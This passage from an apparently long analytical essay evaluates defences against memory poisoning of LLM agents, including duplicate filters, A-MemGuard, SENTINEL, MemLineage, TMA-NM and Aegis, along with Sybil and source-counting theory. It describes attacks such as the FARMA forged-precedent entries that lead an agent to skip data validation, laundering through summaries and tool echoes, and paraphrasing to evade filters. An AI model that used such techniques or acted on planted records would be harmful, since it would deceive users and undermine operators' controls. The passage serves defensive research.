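| Word overlap | 0.60 | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Embedding similarity | 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The zero for word overlap is nearly guaranteed by construction, since no two passages in the released set overlap by more than 0.60. But keeping the overlap that low took little effort. An eight-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, and any attacker has access to a model at least that good.

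The embedding filter did much better than Bara's experiment might suggest. It caught 86% of reworded groups and flagged 1.8% of honest pairs, which looks like a reasonable trade if each pair is considered alone. But a system looking for recurring patterns compares many honest reports on the same topic, so false flags add up. Six honest reports make 15 pairs. If one close pair were enough to flag a group, and the pairs behaved independently, I estimate that the filter would flag about 24% of honest groups of six at the 0.95 threshold and about 86% at the 0.90 threshold. These rough figures suggest that false flags would be most common where honest users agree.

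Rewording also changes how the model itself responds to the passages. Lee and Kim gave one model ten passages per question: the six planted ones, two that supported the correct answer, and two others. The model gave the attacker's answer to 22.8% of questions when the planted passages were reworded, and to 4.0% when they were near-identical copies. The copies still confused the model, which answered only 16.4% of questions correctly (19.2% with reworded passages) and mostly declined to answer or gave some third answer. The result comes from a single model and a fixed mix of passages, and the task was answering questions rather than learning lessons.

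### Screening each item for malice

A second approach ignores the relation between reports and examines each one for signs of an attack. It works when an attack has a recognisable form, such as an instruction to ignore the user or a command that sends files to a stranger. A plain false statement has no such form. "The message server listens on port 9000" reads the same whether the server listens there or not, and the only way to find out is to check the server. A screen that examines the sentence can't make that check, however good it is at spotting manipulation. (In one experiment, which the next section describes, screening refused none of 360 false memories.)

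Bad advice can be just as hard to spot. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a memory that tells an agent to prioritise emails that look urgent. This is sensible office practice, but it can also direct the agent to a phishing email. The paper cites an earlier benchmark, Agent Security Bench, in which detectors built on language models missed 66% of poisoned memory entries because the entries often looked harmless in isolation.

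Wei and colleagues also tried three screens against an attack on an agent that works with electronic health records: a language model acting as an auditor, a small trained classifier, and a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable. They tested each screen on four combinations of model and retrieval method, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in eleven of the twelve tests. In one combination, the classifier also cut the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 83% to 19%. The screens were baselines in a paper that proposes a different defence, and the classifier read at most 25 tokens of each entry, so a more careful effort would probably do better, though it would still face the problem of the port number.

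Screening is harder when a system rewrites its own records. When an agent summarises a session that contained planted material, the agent itself wrote the summary. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that the summary's content is indistinguishable from that of a benign one, so a filter that checks only content can't catch it. A transformation like this, which makes content from an untrusted origin look trusted, is called laundering. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, add that an entry may seem more authoritative when the system distils it into a lesson. They also argue that a cluster of slightly biased memories could shift an agent's behaviour well before any one of them triggered a safety classifier.

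Even perfect detection of false records would not prevent every corruption of a system's memory. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,016 paired cases to compare ways of corrupting how memories form. In some cases they planted fabricated records. In others they used only authentic experiences and changed which ones the system kept or the order in which it merged them. In tests with six language models, all of these interventions could induce the unwanted behaviour, and the defences they tried gave incomplete protection.

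Suppose an agent skips a test in ten sessions, and this causes no problems in six of them. If memory keeps only those six sessions, every record is true, but together they wrongly suggest that skipping the test is safe. Pan and colleagues built their cases to isolate each effect, so their results show that models are susceptible, but not how often an outsider could arrange such a selection in a deployed system. However, an outsider who contributes sessions can choose which of their own sessions to upload.

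### Agreement among stored memories

The remaining approach compares a memory with related ones. A poisoned record may look fine on its own, but if it leads the agent to a different conclusion than several related records do, something is probably wrong with it. A-MemGuard, by Wei and colleagues, uses this approach and is the most developed of the content-based defences here.

When a request comes in, the agent retrieves several related memories, four by default. It then works through the request separately with each memory and writes out the reasoning, which A-MemGuard condenses into a chain of entities and relations. If $\hat{\rho}_i$ is the chain that memory $m_i$ produces, $\hat{P}$ is the set of all the chains, and $\mathcal{M}_r$ is the set of retrieved memories, the agent keeps

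$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{val}} = \{m_i \in \mathcal{M}_r \mid \mathcal{S}_{\text{div}}(\hat{\rho}_i, \hat{P}) \le \tau\}$$

where $\mathcal{S}_{\text{div}}$ measures how far a chain departs from the rest and $\tau$ is the largest departure allowed. In the main version a language model makes this judgement without a numerical threshold. It writes a consensus plan from all the chains and then decides whether each chain is consistent with the plan. A-MemGuard stores the rejected chains in a separate memory of mistakes. Before the agent acts, it compares its plan with those mistakes and reconsiders if it finds a close match.

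This improves on reading entries in isolation. The advice about urgent emails looks reasonable by itself, but its effect becomes visible when the agent applies it to an actual phishing email and three other memories lead to a different conclusion.

The abstract reports that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure fits one stage of one test, the rate at which planted health-record memories got through retrieval, which fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The rate at which the attack succeeded from start to finish fell by less:

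| Attack and task | No defence | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Planted directly, health records | 100% | 6% to 36% |
| Planted directly, general questions | 28% to 54% | 18% to 43% |
| Planted through ordinary queries, general questions | 66% to 67% | 23% to 26% |

The ranges cover different models and retrieval methods. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose in four of eight combinations and fell in the other four, by about 12 points at worst. So A-MemGuard helps considerably on some tasks and only modestly on others, and a planted memory often still has its intended effect.

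The attack succeeds much less often when the agent retrieves more memories. In the health-record test with one model, it succeeded 42% of the time when the agent compared two memories, 36% with four, 28% with six and 4% with eight. Wei and colleagues explain that more memories form a stronger consensus. They state that this assumes only a small fraction of the memory is malicious.

But the vote includes only the few memories that the agent retrieves for one request, so honest entries on other subjects don't help, just as they don't in a shared pool. An attacker who has planted three entries about a rare tool may hold three of the four votes, which makes the honest entry the outlier. As far as I can tell from the design, A-MemGuard would then discard the honest entry and store its reasoning as a mistake to avoid, which would help the attacker.

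As further support for their method, Wei and colleagues extracted entities and relations from benign and malicious records in 17 application scenarios and found that the two kinds shared, on average, less than 1% of their relations. This supports the claim that malicious records lead to distinguishable reasoning. But telling the two groups apart does not show which one to trust, and A-MemGuard uses the majority to choose.

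### When the planted entries are the majority

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, FARMA, built around that weakness. The attack assumes direct write access to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin or a store that several users share, which is more access than a contributor of sessions has.

The planted entries imitate the agent's records of its own past reasoning. An agent that imports patient data is supposed to validate the data first, but the planted entries record that this validation has already happened elsewhere, so the agent skips the check. A simple keyword filter would catch an entry that told the agent to skip validation, but a record of completed work contains none of the suspicious words. The attacker writes three such entries, then ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent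 and mention a growing number of past runs. The repetition makes the entries more likely to be retrieved, and the retrieved entries agree with one another.

Karamchandani and colleagues report 50 trials for each combination. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded at these rates:

| Agent | No defence | Keyword filter | A-MemGuard, rule-based version | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
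| Question answering | 52% | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Online shopping | 48% | 48% | 38% | 0% |

On health records, a version of A-MemGuard that used a language model as judge also stopped nothing, and two other models gave the same results. On the other two tasks, the small reductions under A-MemGuard could be due to chance.

Two features of the experiment make it a harsh test of A-MemGuard. The version Karamchandani and colleagues describe compares new entries with clusters of older ones, whereas the original compares lines of reasoning when memories are used. They also compared each attacked run with a run on an empty memory, and they describe no stock of honest entries that the planted ones had to overcome. If there were none, the planted entries had no competition. The experiment is therefore good evidence that consensus fails when the attacker supplies it, but it doesn't show how many planted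 entries it would take to overcome, say, twenty honest ones.

The attack succeeded less often on the other two tasks, and Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that competing evidence weakened it. The question-answering agent could see two retrieved passages when it made its decision, and the shopping agent could see three product listings, while the health-record agent had only its memory.

Their own defence, SENTINEL, inspects entries as the agent stores them. Four simple layers check keywords, the declared source, a score for how untrusted that source is, and a further list of suspicious phrases. The fifth layer, the Reasoning Guard, combines five signals of forgery into a score:

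$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = 0.2$$

It rejects an entry if $F$ exceeds 0.5. The signals are a mismatch between an entry's source and its content, a claim of more precedents than the store contains, a high density of typical phrases, implausible claims of perfect consistency, and a stereotyped opening. The FARMA attack succeeded every time without the Reasoning Guard and never succeeded when the Guard was the only defense. SENTINEL also accepted all 326 benign entries in the test, so its true false-alarm rate on entries like these is probably below about 1%.

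Karamchandani and colleagues drew the Reasoning Guard's list of typical phrases from FARMA's own templates, then tested the defence on entries from those templates, so a good result was to be expected. By their account, an initial planted entry triggers three of the five signals, which gives it a score of at most 0.6. If rewording removes any one of the three, the score falls to 0.4 or less and the entry passes. That seems to be roughly what happened when they tried a variant that paraphrased to avoid the known patterns. They report that the Reasoning Guard "did not provide significant protection" but give no figure.

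They leave several other tests for future work, including an attacker with full knowledge of the system, real deployments, and memory shared by several agents, which matters most for pooled lessons. The signal that counts precedents looks the most promising to me because it compares a claim with something the system can verify for itself, whereas the phrase lists only match an author's style.

### Cheap, careless and isolated attacks

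Content checks are still useful because many attackers don't try very hard. A word-overlap filter takes little compute and will catch someone who pastes the same text into several accounts. The promotional prompts that Microsoft found contained explicit requests for a lasting recommendation, so a screen for instructions to remember something would probably catch a good share of them. Comparing an entry with related memories helps detect a lone planted entry on a subject where the system has plenty of genuine experience.

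Karamchandani and colleagues report that SENTINEL's checks take under a millisecond per entry, which is fast enough to run them on every entry. In one test by Wei and colleagues, A-MemGuard roughly doubled the text the model had to process, from about 3,600 tokens to 7,800, so an operator might reserve it for requests where a wrong action would do serious damage.

If a repeated pattern fails a check, the operator has good reason to hold it back or show it to a person. Passing shouldn't count in the pattern's favour, because a competent attacker can always reword reports to get past a word-overlap filter, and false reports, like true ones, can be free of suspicious language.

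In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das argue that coordinated attacks "announce themselves in metadata", the information attached to an entry rather than its text. Metadata could help identify reports that look unrelated but come from the same place, if the attacker can't write the metadata too. In FARMA, the attacker could write it, and labelled every planted entry as the agent's own verified work.

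## Recording where each piece of experience came from

Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what the system derived it from. It is useful only if an attacker can't write it, and the FARMA attacker could. The software that stores the item should write the record, because it can identify the channel that delivered the text without reading the text.

### What to record when an item arrives

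Before promoting a repeated pattern, an operator would want at least six facts about each record that shows it:

| Fact to record | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|
| Channel (typed by the user, tool output, web page, uploaded session) | Could an outsider have written this? |
| Contributor's account | Did three reports come from one account? |
| Task | Did the pattern appear in different work? |
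| Time | Did the reports arrive together, and which came first? |
| Parent items | Which records does this summary or skill rest on? |
| Versions of the lessons in use | Did the agent discover the pattern or follow an existing lesson? |

It is easy to forget to record which versions of lessons an agent had loaded during a session. If a skill already tells agents to install packages from a certain registry, agents that load it will do so, and every successful session will look like new support for the practice. SkillClaw records which skills each session used, so it could identify these sessions, which is impossible with a plain count of occurrences.

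*MemLineage* describes one of the more complete formats. Each memory entry names its writer (the user, a particular agent, a tool or an outside party) and the time, and lists its parent entries with a weight for how much each contributed. It also stores hashes (short fingerprints of data) of the original source and of the model's working context when the entry was written. The writer signs the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. A hash can confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but it can't restore a copy that nobody saved. A shared pool would therefore also need readable fields for the task and the lesson versions, which this format lacks.

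An operator may not be able to work these facts out later from the agent's logs, because the logs may never have contained them. In many agents, the surrounding software finds relevant memories and puts them straight into the prompt, which leaves no trace in a log of tool calls. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, rebuilt a known memory attack both in agents like these and in agents that look up memories by calling a tool. The log showed a lookup before the harmful action in all 80 successful attacks where the agent had to call a tool to get the planted memory, but in none of the 141 where the software inserted it.

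Leong calls this contrast directional because the trials came from few distinct scenarios. The current version of this single-author preprint also withdraws an earlier recommendation to use such logs for detecting attacks. But the narrower point, that nobody can recover a lookup the system never logged, hardly depends on statistics. Standard monitoring formats can already record these insertions as separate events, so an operator can fix the problem by turning this on before the records arrive.

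### How summaries and skills lose their origins

Even with a complete log, an agent often acts on a rewritten version of the record. In the single-author preprint *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, that turn conversations into stored facts. In one case, a user mentioned that Alice had been promoted, and mem0 stored the flat statement that Alice's clearance was "admin". Both products made this kind of change for all five wordings of the remark that Kwon tried, while a store that kept each message word for word never did.

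Kwon then gave five models the same false claim about Alice in different wordings and asked them to decide on access requests. When the claim was stated flatly, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests, though that figure depends on the mix of requests. Attributing the claim to a user made a large difference for only one model, whose rate fell to 47%, and falsely attributing it to an official system made no difference for any model. Adding "probably" cut the rate to between 0% and 40%, but four of the five models treated "reportedly" exactly like a flat statement.

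The models responded to how confident the wording was and mostly ignored the source, so a label inside the text gives weak protection. When Kwon attached an "unverified" tag to the mem0 record, the models still wrongly granted 28% to 52% of requests, down from 72%. Telling them to distrust the memory stopped nearly all the wrong grants, but it also led them to refer every request to a person in a companion test where the memory was correct. Asking the extracting model to preserve hedges was more selective and cut wrong grants from 45% to 10%, although an attacker can get around this by writing a confident lie. The scenarios were artificial, so these results show that the effect exists but not how often it causes problems in practice.

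Turning records into skills can also hide a harmful step. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two skill-learning systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, 65 task records in which a harmful step had an innocent-sounding purpose, such as making a backup. A language-model judge flagged 98.5% of the raw records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills SkillX extracted from them.

That drop may overstate how well extraction hides the harm. SkillX made 264 skills from the 65 records, or about four each. If the harmful step ended up in only one of the four, even a perfect judge would flag only a quarter of the skills. Anything2Skill allows a cleaner comparison because its main mode made 30 skills from 27 records. There, the rate fell from 100% to 44.4%. Part of the effect came from the friendly names and descriptions that extraction adds. In samples of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged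 36.7% when it saw only the content and 10% when it saw the whole skill.

Deleting the original records didn't remove the skills. In 10 of 25 test tasks, SkillX selected a skill that the detectors flagged as harmful, and it still did so in 8 after Ying and colleagues deleted the records. These tests measured which skills the system selected, not harm to a live service, and a single model did the extracting, selecting and judging. But the skills are stored in a separate library, so deleting records won't affect them unless each skill lists its source records. Ying and colleagues recommend such links so that removing a record prompts a review of every skill derived from it.

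### Tying authority to origin

If models mostly ignore sources, something outside the model has to act on the label. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, another single-author preprint, proposes a design for this called TMA-NM. It starts from the ways in which an attacker can make an untrusted item look trusted. Suppose a defence $D$ gives each item a label, in the order untrusted, agent-written, trusted. The defence is malleable if, for some item $x$ and some series of transformations $\tau$ available to the attacker,

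$$D(\tau(x)) > D(x)$$

In other words, the attacker can raise an item's standing without any trusted party agreeing to it. Louck describes three routes for this kind of laundering:

- **Self-summary:** the agent rewrites a web page in its own words and saves the result as its own note.
- **Trusted-tool echo:** a trusted tool returns text that the attacker supplied, as when a company's internal search returns a stranger's message.
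- **Manufactured corroboration:** the attacker plants several items that agree, and the system treats their agreement as confirmation.

Planted repetition is a form of manufactured corroboration, but the other two routes may also help a planted pattern become a lesson.

In TMA-NM, a monitor outside the model labels each item on arrival, based only on the channel it came through. Input from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action, the agent's own notes can inform one, and outside content has no authority. When the agent or a tool produces new content, that content inherits the label of its least trusted input. The monitor can't inspect a tool's internal workings, so it trusts a tool's output only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs were trusted. This blocks the self-summary and the tool echo, because rewriting or repeating text doesn't change its label.

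When the agent proposes an action with real consequences, such as a payment, the monitor takes the value that matters, such as the payee's account, and works through these steps:

1. If no untrusted memory pushed the agent towards that value, allow the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted parties confirm the value, allow it.
3. If the user has just approved this exact action, allow it once.
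4. Otherwise, refuse.

Trusted parties are independent if they have separate identities and administrators and no shared data source. A company's own supplier register and its bank's confirmation service would qualify, but ten web pages that agree would not count at all. The user's approval covers one tool, value and amount, so the agent can't reuse it for a different payee.

Louck states three theorems about a small model of this process and checks them with a program that explores every state the model can reach. The first is that any gate that decides from an item's content, or from a link the system infers from content, lets an untrusted item cause an action after one paraphrase. The second is that the same failure occurs if the system doesn't bind labels to origins when it writes an item. The third is that TMA-NM's rules prevent the failure in all 3,270 reachable states.

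The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted parties. Louck also used the program to check that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, but argued by hand that this holds for systems of any size. The third theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because the model's condition for allowing an action is the same as its definition of safety. The proof confirms that no combination of summarising, echoing and repeating gets around the rule, but it assumes the labels are correct.

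The benchmark compares five defences on eight models from six companies:

| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundered attack succeeds | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring content for trust | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracing ancestry | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Tracking data within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Content scoring stopped every direct attack but worked no better than no defence once the attacker had laundered the item. Its rule accepted a value if any item supporting it looked harmless or if at least two items supported it, so an attacker could get a value accepted by repeating it, as with a three-occurrence rule. With TMA-NM, the attack failed in all 192 trials on each laundering route, so a true success rate above about 2% is unlikely for attacks like these.

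Louck wrote the rival defences, and they fail where their rules imply they would. For instance, the defence that tracks data within a session treats stored memory as clean. The comparison is therefore better evidence about which kinds of rule fail than about particular products. In a more realistic test on mem0, the attack succeeded in 50% of 96 trials without TMA-NM and in none with it, while 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through with or without it. The labels survived mem0's rewriting of the text because the monitor stored them separately.

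TMA-NM has two main drawbacks. The user has to approve any action that depends on an untrusted value nobody has confirmed, even when the value is right. The design also protects only actions, so an untrusted memory can still bias what the agent tells the user.

### When the channel label is wrong

All of this assumes the monitor labels each channel correctly. Louck tested part of that assumption by letting the attacker take over some of the trusted parties that confirm values. When the rule required two confirmations, the attack failed with one compromised party but succeeded 67% of the time with two independent ones. If the two shared an administrator or data source, a monitor that had this information counted them as one and blocked the attack. Requiring three confirmations also stopped an attacker who controlled two parties.

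But those tests start with a value the monitor has already labelled untrusted. By the procedure above, a value from a trusted tool passes at the first step without confirmation, so a single compromised tool could supply a false account number by itself. Louck presents the two-party rule as a limit on the damage from one compromised channel, but that seems to hold only when the false value comes from a source other than that channel. Louck does acknowledge that a fully compromised trusted tool is the main remaining risk.

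A label can also be wrong without a break-in. A monitor that checks only the channel would give the user's full authority to the requests that Microsoft found in prefilled links. To prevent this, the assistant would have to record whether the user typed the text or a link supplied it. Similarly, labels in a shared pool have to depend on whose agent will use the item, because an uploaded session is the uploader's own content but a stranger's content to everyone else.

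### When no trusted party can confirm a lesson

In Louck's examples, someone with authority knows the answer, as a bank knows an account number. A pool of users' sessions often has no such authority. One of SkillClaw's useful lessons was to check that an input file exists before parsing it. Every session behind that lesson came from a user the others have no particular reason to trust, so under TMA-NM the lesson would be untrusted whether three sessions supported it or three hundred. No official register confirms lessons like this, so a person would have to approve them. Applied strictly, the design would protect the pool mainly by preventing its lessons from justifying any important action. Louck leaves open how often two trusted sources exist even for routine actions.

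The gate also checks one value at a time, but a lesson is usually a procedure. Some lessons contain a value that a trusted source can confirm, such as a registry address declared in the project's own configuration, but the advice to check for a file contains no such value.

Origin labels can still limit the damage. An operator could let agents follow lessons from strangers' sessions for steps that are easy to undo, but require confirmation before they install software, send data or delete anything. Three of the four harms that Chen and colleagues planted (leaking data, deleting files and redirecting installation) would then need approval. The rule would catch the fourth, switching off safety checks, only if it involved changing a setting. An agent that simply skipped a check would take no action that could require confirmation.

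### Tracing ancestry with weights

TMA-NM treats any untrusted input as enough to make the result untrusted, so one irrelevant web page could taint a whole day's notes. MemLineage tries to avoid this by estimating how much each parent contributed. It gives higher trust numbers to less safe items. If $w(p,c)$ is the weight of parent $p$ in a new entry $c$, the entry's level is

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p\,:\,w(p,c)>\tau} \text{trust}(p)$$

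An entry takes the trust level of its least trusted parent, counting only parents whose weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$. To set the weights, the system can either give full weight to everything in the working context or have a second language model score each parent's influence.

The scoring is more selective but can let untrusted content through, because MemLineage treats an entry as trusted if none of its parents scores above the threshold. An attacker could exploit this by manipulating the scoring model into giving low scores. Repeated summarising could have the same effect without any manipulation. In one of the paper's test schedules, the first weight is 0.9 and each later weight is 30% lower than the one before, so the fifth is $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label would survive four rounds of summarising and disappear in the fifth. A system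 that keeps merging and revising its lessons could easily go through that many rounds.

An operator can instead treat unclear cases as untrusted. Louck tested that stricter default on an imitation of this kind of defence, and the success rate of laundering through summaries fell from 78% to 0%. But tool echoes still succeeded 74% of the time, and the defence blocked every legitimate action whose ancestry was unclear.

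MemLineage's own results support tracing ancestry over relying on signatures alone. In a scripted test of three attacks, signatures alone stopped one and the full system stopped all three. Signatures fail against laundering because the agent wrote the summary itself, so its signature is valid. The evidence from live models is thin. One model took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with it, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16%.

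### A gate or a ranking weight

Both designs use provenance as a gate that blocks certain uses of an item. Provenance can also be used as a ranking weight, so that untrusted items are less likely to reach the model. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. The results are unflattering to Aegis, which makes them more credible, but the paper is another single-author preprint.

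The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which an assistant has to find facts in a long chat history. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges stating a wrong answer, for example that a user with 20 playlists had 15. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the corpus and contained no instructions or hidden triggers. Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, about 35% of its original level.

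Aegis screens every memory before storing it, but the screen refused none of the 360. The screen was reasonably strong by ordinary standards. In a separate test, its strongest version caught 83.2% of malicious instructions hidden in tool output and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious-looking words. (The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, which belongs to a simpler version that caught 62%.) But a wrong playlist count, like a wrong port number, contains nothing that looks malicious to a screen.

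The ranking weight was therefore the only remaining protection. Aegis scores each memory partly by its similarity to the question, with weight $w_s$, and partly by the trust level of its channel, with weight $w_t$. The genuine chat history had a trust level of 0.7 and the planted memories had 0. A planted memory therefore outranks a genuine one when its advantage in similarity is greater than

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

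With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin is 0.175. The planted memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the default trust weight had no measurable effect. Accuracy was 0.317, compared with 0.300 when Karunanidhi turned the trust weight off. Changing the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity raised the margin to 0.544 and accuracy to 0.475.

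In that experiment, though, only the planted memories were untrusted, so the label marked them perfectly. Karunanidhi built two more corpora to remove this advantage:

| Corpus | Accuracy without trust weight | Accuracy with stronger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the planted memories are untrusted | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| Much harmless material is untrusted too, but never the answers | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
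| The true answers are untrusted, and there is no attack | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

The 0.7000 result is inflated because the untrusted material never contained an answer, so ranking it lower also removed distractions. In the last corpus, the stronger weight kept every piece of true evidence out of the results for all 120 questions. The model mostly declined to answer, which is better than answering wrongly but leaves the memory nearly useless. An attacker could also keep genuine content out of the results by getting it relabelled as untrusted.

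The stronger weight seems to have suppressed honest outsiders' evidence more than the attacker's. Planted memories still filled 8.8% of the places in the first corpus, or about 1.3 of the 15 memories the model read for each question, while the true but untrusted evidence in the last corpus filled none. The comparison is rough because the corpora differ, but the likely reason is that only the attacker wrote text to match the questions.

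Karunanidhi argues that no weight would work in conditions like these, because any weight strong enough to resist the attacker would also exclude honest untrusted content. The arithmetic makes this plausible, but the experiments cover only two settings. The model reads 15 memories, so it can still read an honest untrusted one when a few trusted ones rank higher, and a margin just above 0.32 might exclude less of the honest content than 0.544 did.

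Karunanidhi suggests instead a quota that would reserve a limited share of the 15 places for untrusted content. Planted memories couldn't take more than that share, and honest untrusted memories wouldn't have to compete with trusted ones for it. Nobody has tested this. Within the reserved share, planted memories would still be ranked against honest untrusted ones by similarity, and they might well rank higher.

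For lessons, a gate on actions looks safer than a ranking weight because an attacker can't get past it by imitating the wording of a question. If the operator sets the gate so that untrusted records can't count as evidence at all, the system will learn nothing from a shared pool, much as the last corpus lost its answers. The pool stays useful if the system can read those records but not act on them alone. Even then, TMA-NM wouldn't have prevented the wrong playlist count, because that was an answer, not an action.

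### Authentic origins and true claims

A claim can be false even when its provenance record correctly shows who supplied it and how it arrived. For example, if honest users upload sessions that contain a package's misleading error message, the lesson drawn from those sessions is wrong even though the record lists the correct account, time and channel for each one.

Claims can also become false after an honest person makes them. In another of Kwon's tests, a user correctly mentioned that Alice was an administrator, but she later lost the role in a session that never reached the memory. Both products kept the old role as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with one and 75% with the other. A timestamp would have shown when the user made the remark, but not that it was no longer true.

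When Kwon let the agent check the memory against a second source, a staff directory, all three models tested decided every request correctly. The directory was reliable by design, but a shared pool may have only other users' reports to check against. Provenance can show that those reports came from different accounts, but three accounts with valid signatures may still belong to one person.

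## Counting independent sources instead of repetitions

When three accounts report the same problem, an operator deciding whether to promote the pattern needs to know how many people found it independently. The answer can be between one and three, because even honest people may have relied partly on the same evidence.

### The effective number of sources

Statisticians usually handle the in-between cases by calculating the effective number of sources, which is how many fully independent reports would carry the same information as a set of correlated ones. Bara derives it for several reporters who read the same document and each estimate a quantity from it. Any error in the document, with variance $\sigma^2$ (its average squared size), is the same in every report. Each reporter also makes a separate reading error, with variance $\nu^2$.

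If we average $m$ reports, the reading errors partly cancel but the document's error stays, so the average has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\nu^2}{m}$$

If the reports were fully independent, each based on its own document, the average of $n$ of them would have a variance of $(\sigma^2+\nu^2)/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number:

$$n = \frac{m(\sigma^2+\nu^2)}{m\sigma^2+\nu^2} = \frac{m}{1+r(m-1)}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

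Here $r$ is the correlation between any two reports, or the share of their error variance they have in common. Every report counts in full if $r$ is 0, and all the reports together count as one if $r$ is 1. For values in between, the effective number of reports cannot exceed $1/r$, however many arrive. Survey statisticians have used the same correction since the 1960s.

Bara estimated these quantities on the same kind of task as in the duplicate-removal experiment, using a small language model that read memos about the revenue of 100 invented companies. The memos contributed a variance of about 2,519 and the reading errors about 5,108, so $r$ was 0.33 and 32 reports on one memo were equivalent to about 2.85 independent ones.

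But this assumes that the model makes a fresh mistake each time it reads the memo. In fact, it tended to repeat the same mistake, and the reading errors had a correlation of 0.719 with each other. That part of the reading error is also common to all the reports, so it belongs in the numerator:

$$r = \frac{2519 + 0.719 \times 5108}{2519 + 5108} \approx 0.81$$

With this correlation, 32 reports are worth only about 1.2.

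| Reports on one memo | Effective number, $r = 0.33$ | Effective number, $r = 0.81$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 2.42 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 3.03 | 1.23 |

A promotion rule that required three effective sources would take more than 200 reports on one memo to satisfy in the first case, and no number of reports would satisfy it in the second.

### More reports compared with more sources

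Bara then measured what happens when a system ignores this correction. For each of 300 other invented companies, the model produced up to 32 reports from a single memo. A program combined the reports as if they were independent and computed a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The interval contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one report, but 26.3% of the time with 32.

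The extra reports made the program much more confident but barely more accurate. For companies with revenues of around 500, averaging 32 reports instead of using one reduced the typical error from about 96 to 87. But treating the reports as independent shrinks the interval by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$, or nearly six.

Bara held the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. The interval contained the true revenue 40.0% of the time when all 16 reports came from one memo, and 92.7% of the time when each report had its own memo. The latter rate was the same as for an interval that took the memos into account. Having many reports is therefore harmless as long as each has its own source.

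Knowing which reports shared a memo helped a great deal but didn't fully solve the problem. A program that corrected for the shared memo, but not for the repeated reading mistakes, had coverage between 85% and 94%. Correcting for both raised coverage to between 94% and 95.3%. Bara tried the second correction only after seeing that the first was not enough, so that result is exploratory, although the estimate of 0.719 came from separate companies.

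The experiments used one small model and one kind of artificial memo, and the formula is exact only if the errors follow a bell curve and every pair of reports is equally correlated. The formula is harder to apply to lessons because Bara could estimate $r$ from reports whose true revenues were known, while an operator usually has no list of true lessons to compare reports with. It also describes honest errors, so counting three reports from one adversary as one source doesn't account for that source lying.

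A cruder method is to group the records by origin and count the groups, which amounts to setting $r$ to 1 within a group and 0 between groups. If one contributor uploads three sessions showing a pattern and two others upload one each, the pattern has five reports but three sources. This method undercounts when a contributor met the problem in three unrelated projects, and overcounts when different contributors share a cause that nobody recorded. As Bara points out, provenance can show that two reports have a common origin but can't rule one out.

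Counting groups also gives an attacker a reason to pose as several groups. Readers can't tell from the text of the reports alone whether they are independent, so the grouping depends on knowing who controls each account.

### Why separate accounts may not be separate people

In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, Douceur gave the classic argument that it is very hard to know whether sources are independent. Douceur considered computer networks with no central authority, where a participant sees others only as identities that send messages. Without a trusted agency to vouch for these identities, the participant can test each one directly or rely on other identities to vouch for it.

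In a direct test, two identities can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. The tests also have to happen at the same time, because otherwise one computer can solve a puzzle for each identity in turn and create as many identities as it likes.

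Vouching makes the problem worse because if the network accepts any newcomer that $q$ existing members vouch for, an attacker who controls $q$ identities can admit an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain extra identities if the honest members don't test identities at the same time. Douceur concluded that a large network could prevent this only if everyone had nearly equal resources and all members tested all identities simultaneously, which isn't realistic.

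A company that runs a shared pool of agent sessions is in a better position because it can act as the central authority itself, but only if it checks who is behind each account. If it accepts anyone with an email address, it relies on email providers to tell people apart, and they never promised to limit each person to one address. Douceur warned about this kind of hidden reliance, since a provider can change its rules for unrelated reasons and weaken every system that depended on them.

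### Verification, age and the cost of entry

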